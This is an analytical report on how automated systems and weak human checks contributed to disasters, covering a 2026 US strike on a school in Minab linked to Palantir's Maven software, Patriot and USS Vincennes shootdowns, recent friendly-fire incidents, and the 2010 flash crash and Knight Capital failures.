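Target vetting, the military procedure in which staff check the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target, is optional. Central Command reviewed its targets before the campaign, but it is unclear whether anyone requested vetting for this one. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on precision warfare quoted in Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, believes nobody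 went back to verify whether the site was still military or whether civilians were inside.

Under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon had also cut the units that work to prevent civilian harm by about 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people across the department. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm specialist reviewed the Minab site before the strike. At ten minutes per target, checking 1,000 targets would take ten people about 17 hours each and one person about 167 hours. Ten minutes might have been enough to identify the school, since Reuters found it in Iranian business listings, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. But it is unclear whether the larger team would have checked every target on the first day's list.

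Bloomberg's sources said Palantir's Maven software included the school among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day, and that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. Some expected Maven to flag outdated or contradictory intelligence by itself, but it didn't flag the school. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software caused the strike.

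Palantir later added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that people missed. Erfan treats this as a fix for the gap that contributed to the strike. The addition is weak evidence of fault, because a company might sensibly add such a function after any accident involving bad data. But it suggests that the version in use in February could not do everything some of its users expected.

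Erfan's headline that the Pentagon blamed AI overstates the reporting. Bloomberg's sources cited old intelligence and staff cuts as well as reliance on AI, and the Pentagon's spokesperson declined to discuss the case while the investigation was open.

### Accurate software and wrong data

Software can process its data correctly and still recommend the wrong target. Suppose a program has to find every Revolutionary Guard facility on a list and rank them by importance. If the list describes a school as a Guard facility, the program will work as designed and include the school. A more capable program would do the same unless someone had also given it a way to check the entry and told it to do so.

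An ordinary accuracy test could miss this problem. If testers checked Maven's recommendations against the official target database, they would count the school as a correct recommendation. To find the error, they would need evidence from outside the database, such as recent images, a map or someone who knows the town.

Maven's accuracy at recognising objects, such as the 60 percent it scored in published tests, does little to explain the Minab strike. The school was not hidden and the military already had its coordinates, so even a perfect recognition algorithm would have confirmed only that a building was there. Air Force Times, discussing the strike, quotes a Ukrainian developer who says that automatic targeting finds less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. That is a serious limit when a drone is searching for a hidden tank, but it did not apply to the school.

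Combining more than 150 sources doesn't necessarily help either. If ten of them take their description of a building from the same old entry, they amount to one piece of evidence, and treating them as ten separate pieces would be correlation neglect. No published account says how many of Maven's sources described the school as military, or where they got the description.

Even a small share of wrong entries matters in a large campaign. The next table uses invented error rates, because the real rate is unknown, and assumes that the entries used in the campaign are typical of the database. The last column shows how many randomly chosen entries someone would have to check thoroughly for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one error.

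| Share of entries that are wrong | Wrong targets among 1,000 | Wrong targets among 13,000 | Entries to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 13 | about 3,000 |
| 1% | 10 | 130 | about 300 |
| 5% | 50 | 650 | about 60 |

If each entry took an hour, ten analysts could check 300 entries in three or four days. If the military had done this before the war and found several errors, commanders would have known that the database was not safe to use without a further check. A sample would be less useful if errors were very rare, but analysts could draw it mainly from the oldest entries and from buildings close to houses, where mistakes are more likely or more harmful.

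AI could do some of this checking. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could compare targets with public services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person. Suppose that 1 percent of 13,000 entries are wrong, and that the software flags 80 percent of the wrong entries and 5 percent of the right ones. It would raise about 750 alerts, and 104 of them would be correct. Although that is only 14 percent, the aid would be very useful, because reviewing the alerts at ten minutes each would take analysts 125 hours, compared with almost 2,200 hours for the whole list.

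In the same example, if the software examined an entry and raised no alert, the chance that the entry was wrong would fall from 1 percent to about 0.2 percent. If nobody had built the check into the system, the chance would still be 1 percent. An officer who wrongly believed that Maven looked for old data would therefore take the lack of an alert as reassurance, a form of automation bias, and underestimate the risk by a factor of about five.

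### Whether to blame AI

Officials initially told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and that it probably reflected a common human mistake in wartime. Semafor's sources made the same argument and pointed out that the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets, which the school was not. An analysis described in Heise's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* found that a chatbot such as Claude apparently had no decisive part in selecting the target.

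The age of the error supports this view. The label had been wrong for about a decade, and people had missed it or failed to correct it in several reviews unrelated to the pace of this war. In Syria in the mid-2010s, before Maven existed in its present form, American target data was sometimes 10 or 20 years old. A staff working by hand from the same database might well have hit the same school.

Bloomberg's account supports a different conclusion, that the speed of AI-assisted targeting and the staff's reliance on it removed the check that would have caught the wrong database entry before the strike. In a slower campaign, an analyst preparing the strike might have opened a recent image, searched for the building online or asked the vetting staff to look at it. Maven made it practical to prepare a very large opening attack quickly, and some staff apparently assumed that the system was doing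 the checking they no longer had time to do.

These accounts agree on most of the facts but differ on whether a staff without Maven would have noticed the school. Nobody has shown that it would have, and there is reason to doubt it, because earlier reviewers had more time and also left the database unchanged. But reviewers maintaining thousands of entries in peacetime may be less careful than a staff about to fire missiles at one of the listed sites. On the available evidence, the old label was clearly a cause of the strike, and reliance on Maven is a plausible contributing cause.

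Some of the decisions that mattered were not about AI. Senior leaders ordered the opening assault and cut the civilian-harm staff, which increased the number of targets and left fewer people to question them. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once ran Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also called targeting a moribund career field, after the military had spent two decades concentrating on counterterrorism.

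The time pressure was also largely self-imposed. The building could not move and was not about to fire on anyone, so commanders could have postponed that one strike for a day with little military disadvantage, even if they believed it was a naval facility.

David Petraeus, a retired general and former head of Central Command, said in October that a person had made the final decision on Minab. That is probably right, but it does little to show whether the person reviewed the target. An approver whose only evidence is the words "Revolutionary Guard facility" will approve the target, whether the words come from Maven or from a paper folder. Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September said more generally that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics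 warn*). Congress has also been considering legislation on the subject, including a House committee's proposal to extend the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons to mission planning (*Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Air & Space Forces Magazine).

### The unpublished inquiry

The Pentagon probably has most of the evidence needed to judge between these explanations. An independent investigation that began in March interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. On 19 May Cooper said the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). In July members of Congress demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school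 strike*, 2026). By September, officials were telling Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months.

On 13 October, Representative Jason Crow asked Hegseth for a publication date. Two days later, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections. The Pentagon had not announced a date by 23 October.

Records of the target's history would be the most useful part of a published report. If the school was on a list of first-day targets before the staff began using Maven, the case for blaming the old database would be much stronger. If it was added only when Maven ranked it, the software had a larger role. The records might also show what Maven displayed about the building, who opened the file, how long they spent on it and whether they looked at anything besides the military label. If nobody opened the file for more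 than a few seconds, that would be strong evidence that staff approved the target without reviewing it.

Investigators would also need to know why people skipped checks. Messages or interviews could show whether someone decided against vetting because they thought Maven had done it, had run out of time or had always trusted that database. Training materials would show whether the staff had reason to expect warnings about old data. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* calls for operators, commanders and legal advisers to document their decisions in a form that outsiders can review. Without such records, investigators have to rely on the memories of people who had a very busy day and have reasons to blame the software or each other.

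Missiles also hit a public health clinic on the base, according to OPB. If the clinic had an outdated military label too, the problem extended beyond the school. An audit of all 1,000 first-day targets could count the wrong entries that reached the final list and those that staff removed. If staff removed 50 outdated entries and missed one, they were checking the targets. They probably weren't if they removed none.

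The military could also test the effect of tempo directly. It could give experienced analysts old target files, some of them known to be out of date, and randomly vary whether they use Maven and whether they have minutes or hours. If the analysts with hours found most of the outdated files and those with minutes missed them, with or without Maven, lack of time would be the main problem. If those using Maven missed more than others with the same amount of time, reliance on the software would be part of the problem. If even the analysts with hours and no Maven missed most of the outdated files, slowing down would do little good until someone corrected the database.

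## Air defence with seconds to decide: Patriot in 2003 and the USS Vincennes

Commanders could have postponed the Minab strike, because a school can't move. An air-defence crew seldom has that option, since the object on its radar may be a missile that will arrive within minutes or seconds. In two well-documented cases, crews made opposite mistakes. In 2003 crews of Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, acted on a computer's wrong classifications and killed three airmen on their own side. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner with about 290 people on board because they believed it was descending to attack, although their radar data showed it was climbing.

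### How Patriot classifies a track

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and several launchers. When the radar detects an object, the computer starts a track, a running record of the object's position, height, speed and direction. It compares the track with stored descriptions of missiles and aircraft. It can also send a coded radio query, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), which equipment on a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains that the lack of an answer counts towards classifying a track as a hostile missile. The operators see the classification as a symbol on a screen.

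In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), a psychologist who worked on US Army air defence for more than 35 years, describes how the operator's role depends on Patriot's mode. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it, so a human is in the loop. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so the human is on the loop. An operator can also abort a missile in flight.

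Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly and mistakes are more likely. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, the guidance was not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews had to stop ballistic missiles, which leave too little time for people to handle each step. Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) give flight times of three to four minutes for one Iraqi missile and six to seven for another. A crew has less time than that, because the radar must first detect the missile.

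### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Its computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on a radar's signal, and the symbol on the screen showed it heading straight for the battery. The crew queried the track and got no answer. They had about one minute to decide. They fired, and the missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

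The British inquiry found many contributory causes. One was that the computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile covered types from all over the world and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The inquiry thought much narrower criteria, based on the threat from Iraq, would have been better.

The Tornado's IFF equipment had probably lost power without any warning in the cockpit. Ground staff had tested it before the flight, but investigators found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. There was a procedure for returning with broken IFF, but the crew could follow it only if they knew about the fault. The Patriot battery could send the encrypted Mode 4 query, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, a simpler query that all coalition aircraft could answer. The inquiry concluded that the missing codes made the accident more likely, though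 loading them would not have helped if a power failure had disabled both modes.

The battery also lacked its communications equipment, which was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They couldn't see the wider air picture, which might have shown them a friendly aircraft with broken IFF.

With so little information, the crew's check added almost nothing. The computer had already used the missing IFF answer to classify the track, so treating a second missing answer as confirmation would be counting the same evidence twice, an error called correlation neglect.

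The inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. According to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had followed the rules.

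It is unclear which mode the battery was in. The Ministry of Defence says the crew decided to launch, while Hawley's account implies the battery was in automatic mode. In either mode, the crew could have prevented the shot.

### The F-16 and the F/A-18

A day later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* reports that the battery had locked on in preparation for firing.

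Other pilots had similar scares. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes the analyst Lambeth, who describes aircrews manoeuvring hard and calling radar planes to get a Patriot to break its lock. Robert Riggs, a television reporter embedded with a battery, saw its computer label friendly aircraft as incoming ballistic missiles and sometimes show missiles that didn't exist (*PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004)). The number of aircraft Patriot shot down therefore understates how often it misclassified tracks.

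After the Tornado shootdown, commanders ordered batteries to put their launchers on standby. The computers could stay in automatic mode but couldn't fire until someone made a launcher ready, which was meant to give people a chance to check the computer's decision.

This arrangement failed on 2 April. In Hawley's account, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track, and the officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered "Bring your launchers to ready" to prepare for a possible engagement. The batteries were in automatic mode, which the officer either didn't know or had forgotten, so the first available launcher fired. Since there was no ballistic missile, the interceptor's seeker instead found a US Navy F/A-18 flying nearby, and the interceptor killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

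Central Command's summary differs from Hawley's account. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two batteries and the command centre each mistook the jet itself for a missile, and the command centre then ordered two launches. Each unit's report made the others more confident. In Hawley's version, the computer targeted a track that wasn't the jet, so a working IFF system on the jet might not have helped.

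In both versions, agreement between people was weak evidence, because the same interference or the same aircraft could have fooled more than one radar.

### Two errors in 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened its assigned areas, with eight successes and one probable success. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every missile engaged.

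With so many friendly flights, even a tiny error rate leads to accidents. The table holds the number of real missiles at nine and varies the chance that Patriot fires at a friendly aircraft on any given flight.

| Chance of firing at a friendly aircraft, per flight | Expected number fired at in 41,000 flights | Share of engagements against real missiles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 18% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 69% |
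| 1 in 20,500 (the 2003 record) | 2 | 82% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 96% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.04 | 99.5% |

By this measure, Patriot correctly left friendly aircraft alone on 99.995 percent of flights. But Hawley (2007) points out in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that 2 of the 11 Patriot engagements by American units, or 18 percent, were against friendly aircraft. The error rate would have to be about 1 in 390,000 flights to give a 90 percent chance of hitting no friendly aircraft in the whole campaign.

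The required rate per observation is even lower, because several batteries could see the same aircraft. If each of 60 batteries had observed every flight once, there would have been about 2.5 million chances for a mistake, and the rate would have to be 1 in 23 million.

Whether 82 percent is good enough depends on the type of target. The MIT slides suggest that failing to stop a ballistic missile could kill thousands of people, while shooting down a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten. If the first error is 100 times as bad as the second, firing makes sense whenever the probability that the target is a missile is above about 1 percent.

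The case for firing at a suspected anti-radiation missile is much weaker. Such a missile mainly endangers the battery itself, so failing to fire at a real one may be about as harmful as firing at a target that isn't one, which would put the threshold for firing near 50 percent. The Tornado was the only target that American Patriots engaged as an anti-radiation missile. All the correct engagements were against ballistic missiles, so the overall figure of 82 percent does not show how accurate the Patriots were against suspected anti-radiation missiles.

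### Training, trust and the remedies

Earlier tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. Hawley found that operators weren't taught this in training, and that using Patriot in 1991 had left the Army overconfident. Crews repeated set drills until they could perform them quickly, but had little practice with ambiguous cases. The Army also put inexperienced people in key positions. Its own board of inquiry called the system "too lethal" for crews with such limited training.

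According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly for ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to follow all the aircraft around them. Watching for rare events is hard in any case. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for Hawley's study, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

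The Defense Science Board identified three shortfalls. Mode 4 had performed badly, as it had in many exercises. Patriot, radar aircraft and warships did not share a reliable picture of the airspace. The operating procedure was largely automatic, which suited a heavy missile attack but not a sky full of friendly aircraft. The Board recommended more operator control, and software, displays and training to support it.

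Hawley supports better training and oversight but doubts that people can ever supervise such a system reliably. He argues that a poorly trained crew makes an automated system fully automatic in practice. Both views have some merit. Without a better radio link, more control would not have helped the crew that shot down the Tornado much, because they had no other evidence to use. With the link, a well-trained crew might have used the minute to ask whether a friendly aircraft was returning.

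The Army later added oversight and taught operators to question the computer's classifications. But in 2017 Hawley reported that training was not much longer and that similar mistakes still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

Immediately after the F/A-18 accident, the Air Force took the more drastic step of barring Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. This protected aircraft, but getting authorisation often took longer than the time available to engage a ballistic missile. No more missiles came during the campaign, so the restriction was never tested against one.

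### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The ship's Aegis system combined radar tracking, displays and weapons control. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructs the next seven minutes from the ship's recordings.

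| Time (GMT) | What the aircraft was doing | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | Climbing through 900 feet, 47 nautical miles away | Detected it and began tracking |
| 06:50 | Approaching, about 40 miles away | Picked up a military IFF code and announced an F-14 fighter |
| 06:52 | Climbing through 10,000 feet, about 20 miles away | Held fire, although the captain had permission to engage |
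| 06:53:45 | Still climbing, about 15 miles away | Soon began reporting a descent |
| 06:54:05 | Still climbing, above 12,000 feet | Captain turned the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | At 13,500 feet, 8 miles away | Two missiles hit the aircraft |

The airliner was in its assigned air corridor and sending a civilian IFF code throughout. The military code appeared only briefly and may have come from another aircraft at Bandar Abbas, because the operator had left the query aimed at the airport instead of moving it with the airliner. From then on, most of the team was convinced the aircraft was an F-14. American intelligence had warned of a possible attack that weekend, the aircraft didn't answer radio warnings, and it was 27 minutes behind schedule. Regional guidance also told crews to treat every track from Iran as "unknown assumed enemy".

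The most damaging reports came from a crew member who repeatedly announced that the aircraft was descending and speeding up, even though the altitude on that person's own screen was rising. Medical experts thought stress might have led the crew member to reject information that didn't fit an attack, an effect they called "scenario fulfillment". Three other people supported the reports, but investigators couldn't tell whether they had done so independently.

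The captain was focused mainly on the gunboats. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and the ship was turning hard at high speed to aim the other. The large shared displays couldn't show live altitude, so the captain depended on a senior officer's spoken reports. That officer could have seen the correct altitude with a glance at the console, but later explained, "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people".

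Senior officers disagreed about whether the false report of a descent mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the captain would probably have fired anyway, because even a climbing aircraft could attack and time was running out. General George Crist of Central Command thought the last report might have been pivotal. The captain had already held fire once because the ship had detected no signals from an attack radar, which suggests that accurate information could have made a difference. But he had less than a minute to make the final decision, and Iranian aircraft had missiles with a range of up to 13 miles.

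The official investigation doesn't support Kahn and colleagues' description of the Vincennes as a case of algorithm aversion, in which Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected its answer. Crowe wrote that Aegis was never meant to identify the type of aircraft, which remained a matter for human judgment. A crew member entered the incorrect F-14 label, and people trusted it once it was in the system. The team did disregard accurate altitude data.

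Always trusting the machine would have helped on the Vincennes, at least with the altitude, but the Patriot crews followed nearly the same rule. A rule of always trusting people would have let a Patriot crew question a false track, but on the Vincennes people made the error. It is safer to look for a quick check that could prove the current belief wrong. The Vincennes crew could have done this by reading one number, but the battery that shot down the Tornado needed information from outside its own radar, which its crew couldn't easily get.

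The Pentagon promised better displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Crowe wanted the shared displays to show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending.

### When waiting means being hit

Some attacks are too fast for a person to approve each shot. Many warships carry a radar-guided gun to shoot down missiles that get past their other defences. If the gun can reach 1,500 metres and the missile flies at 300 metres a second, the gun has five seconds to hit it. If a person takes those five seconds to notice an alert and approve firing, the missile reaches the ship.

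Automatic fire is easier to justify here than in the wider sky because the gun covers a small area, where few friendly aircraft should be flying low and fast towards the ship. A miss could also kill many of the crew. The gun can still make mistakes, but requiring approval for each shot would make it almost useless.

A large salvo can contain too many missiles for one operator to approve every shot in time. If 20 missiles arrive within a minute and each approval takes ten seconds, the operator can approve only six shots, leaving 14 missiles without a response. Extra operators could share the work if each had a separate target and enough time. Hawley criticises Patriot's automatic mode but accepts that a high level of automation is necessary against such attacks. An operator who distrusts the system and checks every target could be as dangerous as one who never checks.

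An alert is also more likely to be correct during a salvo. Suppose a system correctly identifies 98 percent of missiles and 98 percent of friendly aircraft. If it classifies 20 missiles and two friendly aircraft, 99.8 percent of its alerts will be correct on average. If it classifies one missile and 4,000 friendly aircraft, only about 1 percent will be. A commander could sensibly let the same system fire automatically in the first situation and forbid it in the second.

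### Decisions before the attack

When people can't approve each shot, they can decide beforehand which mode the system uses, where and for how long it may fire, and what kinds of target it may fire at. Each of these choices would have affected the Patriot accidents in 2003.

Limiting the time spent in automatic mode can greatly reduce the danger to friendly aircraft. If crews had used it only for ten minutes around each of the nine Iraqi missiles, it would have been on for 90 minutes in 30 days, or 0.2 percent of the time. If friendly flights were spread evenly over that period, their exposure to automatic fire would have been 480 times lower than with automatic mode always on. This would work only if other sensors gave warning of a launch, and false warnings would add to the exposure.

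The choice of target class matters because threats differ in how much harm they do and how easily the computer can recognise them. Restricting automatic fire to ballistic missiles could have protected the Tornado, if the battery was in automatic mode, but it would not have saved the F/A-18, because the computer had classified it as a ballistic missile.

Commanders can also limit the area in which a system may fire. The Defense Science Board recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft, and the British inquiry found that the Tornado's route had been planned without taking the Patriot batteries into account. But an enemy can also fly along a corridor. In 1988 air corridors covered more than half the Persian Gulf, and Crowe thought that being inside one was little indication of an aircraft's intentions.

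The F/A-18 accident shows how choosing the mode can go wrong. The order to make launchers ready was a human decision, but in Hawley's account the officer didn't realise that it would cause an immediate shot. Human approval means little when the person doesn't know what the machine will do next. A warning that the launcher would fire as soon as it was ready might have helped.

American requirements for "positive human control" don't specify what the person in control must know. Hawley calls the term poorly defined and says developers may think "a warm body" at the controls satisfies it. For control exercised in advance to be useful, the person would at least have to understand the system's current mode, know which sensors are working and still be able to stop it.

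### Friendly fire during recent drone and missile attacks

Isolation and faulty identification were still problems two decades after the Patriot accidents. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a Super Hornet, a newer version of the F/A-18, that was about to land on an American carrier in the Red Sea. The crew mistook it for a cruise missile during an attack by Yemen's Houthi movement. Both aviators ejected. About a minute later, a second missile from the Gettysburg passed just behind another Super Hornet.

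TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes the Navy's investigation. The ship's IFF had been failing intermittently, and the people on duty didn't know it wasn't working. The data link that should have shown friendly positions was also unreliable. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group and had not helped plan that day's mission. Some calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored.

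The Navy concluded that the captain was wrong to shoot, given all the information available, but also found that earlier failures had left the captain with a poor picture of events. It has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. The accident also shows why a commander shouldn't assume that nearly everything approaching during a salvo is hostile, since aircraft that have been fighting the attackers sometimes need to return while the attack is still under way.

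Friendly fire can still happen when a person controls each shot. On 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). All six crew members survived. The statement blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses", which could suggest a missile battery, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was probably responsible. Its pilot may have been responding to Iranian drones, according to AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*. If one pilot shot down all three aircraft, that pilot made the same mistake three times without any automatic firing mode.

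Small drones make identification harder still. In September 2026, the US military tested defences against them in the Arizona desert during the Falcon Peak exercise. Vincent (2026), in *What’s unique about Northcom’s Falcon Peak 26.2 counter-drone exercise*, quotes spokesperson Becky Farmer as saying that "by the time your eyes see it, it might be too late". Near the Mexican border, troops also have to distinguish smugglers' drones from hobbyists'. Detecting drones farther away gives people more time, and different kinds of sensor may give them independent evidence.

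At least 20 companies took part in the exercise, and all had to connect their equipment to the same command software. Vincent (2026) reports in *How AI agents are informing JIATF-401's procurement plans after Falcon Peak* that the military now has common standards for testing such systems and was still analysing the results in early October. Common standards should make it easier to compare products, but the number of trials limits what a test can establish. The exercise offered between 15 and 30 opportunities to intercept drones, and even 30 trials without an error would be consistent with an error rate of nearly 10 percent.

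Testers also learn little about false alarms from intercepting hostile drones unless harmless aircraft take part. To show with 95 percent confidence that a system fires on fewer than 1 in 390,000 friendly flights, they would need more than a million such flights without the system firing on any of them. No exercise could provide that many, so commanders will have to rely partly on simulation and on limits to where and when the system may fire automatically.

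## Automated trading: the 2010 flash crash and Knight Capital

Financial markets have some of the best records of failures in automated systems that act faster than people can. High-frequency traders use computers that buy and sell within thousandths or millionths of a second, according to the Congressional Research Service's *High Frequency Trading* (2016), so no person can approve each trade. Exchanges record when every trade happens, which lets investigators work out what each program did and when somebody could have stopped it.

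In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell 5 to 6 percent in a few minutes and recovered almost as fast. On 1 August 2012, software at the broker Knight Capital sent unwanted orders for 45 minutes while staff looked for the fault.

### A large order in a nervous market

The staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The crash began in the market for the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Worries about European government debt had already pushed prices down that day, and offers to buy E-minis had fallen 55 percent since early morning.

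At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. Its program was set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and it finished in 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, which the company had made partly by hand and partly with programs that took account of price and time, the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours.

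| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program starts selling |
| 2:41–2:44 | High-frequency traders, who had been buying, start selling too, and the E-mini falls about 3 percent |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-frequency traders pass contracts back and forth, and the price falls another 1.7 percent |
| 2:45:28 | The futures exchange automatically pauses trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and prices steady and soon start to rise |
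| About 2:51 | The program finishes selling |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back near realistic prices |

The 9 percent rule works if heavy trading means plenty of buyers. But in those 14 seconds before the pause, high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their holdings. For that volume alone, the rule required the program to sell about 2,400 more contracts, 12 times as many as these traders had added. The program followed its instructions and sold faster because other machines were trading with each other.

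The fund's staff had 13 minutes between the start of the sale and the lowest price, long enough to switch the program off if they realised what it was doing. But nobody could have worked out the cause of the final 1.7 percent fall while it was happening.

### What the pauses did

The pause came from Stop Logic, a safeguard at CME, the company that runs the futures exchange. Many investors leave stop-loss orders, which sell automatically when the price drops to a chosen level. Each sale can push the price low enough to trigger the next investor's order. IFM (2011), an educational institute for the futures industry, explains that Stop Logic is meant to prevent this chain reaction by pausing the market.

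The five-second pause was too short for a person to understand the crash, but it was long enough for some selling pressure to ease and for buyers to come back. The fund's program still had about 40,000 contracts to sell, more than half its order, and it sold them in roughly six minutes while prices were rising quickly. The program had helped push prices down earlier, but once there were enough buyers, it could sell even faster without doing so. The timing is good evidence that the pause helped, although prices might have fallen far enough to attract buyers without it.

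The fall spread to individual shares because some traders had been buying cheap E-minis and selling the matching shares. Programs at many trading firms then stopped automatically because prices had moved too far. People at those firms had to work out whether the data was wrong, how much the firm had lost, and whether there had been some disaster they hadn't heard about. Many firms stayed out of the market. Some traded by hand but could follow only a few securities, because volume had risen nearly tenfold.

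Selling continued, and for some shares the only quotes left were placeholders, which firms posted at absurd prices because they had to quote something. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. Of the 2 billion shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00, over 98 percent traded within 10 percent of their 2:40 price, which leaves up to 40 million that did not.

Pausing made sense for each firm, but together the pauses removed buyers from a market that was still open. The futures exchange halted trading for buyers and sellers at the same time, so nobody had to sell while buyers were absent.

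### The dispute over the cause

The joint report traced the chain of events back to the mutual fund's order. CME Group (2010) objected that the order was a genuine hedge for a $75 billion portfolio and made up only 1.3 percent of the day's E-mini volume, and less than 9 percent of the volume while the program was running. These percentages understate the order's importance, because much of the volume was the same contracts being traded back and forth. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors reducing their holdings sold over 80,000 contracts net, and those increasing them bought about 50,000. The fund accounted for 35,000 of the sales. Without it, purchases would have slightly exceeded sales, assuming everyone else had behaved the same way.

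Kyle argues in *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash* that high-frequency traders held too few contracts to have caused or prevented the crash. Their holdings peaked at about 3,300 contracts, less than 5 percent of the fund's order. Kyle finds that they softened the fall at first by buying, then made it worse by selling, and that their trading with each other sped up the fund's program.

In 2015 American authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel, which made the market look weaker than it was. Sarao pleaded guilty the following year, but his plea doesn't establish how much his orders contributed to the crash on 6 May.

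These explanations are mostly compatible. A big sell order reached a market with few buyers, and the programs trading there amplified its effect. No program had to malfunction for this to happen, so testing each one separately would probably not have revealed the danger.

### Knight Capital's faulty update

Knight's problem was an ordinary software fault. The firm handled about 10 percent of all US share trading, and one of its systems, a router called SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the fault. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

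In July 2012 Knight was preparing the router for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code reused a yes-or-no setting that had once switched on an old function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had left it on its servers. In 2005 it had moved the counter that tracked when a Power Peg order was complete, and it never tested the function again. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. On that server, the setting would still start Power Peg, which would not stop when an order was complete.

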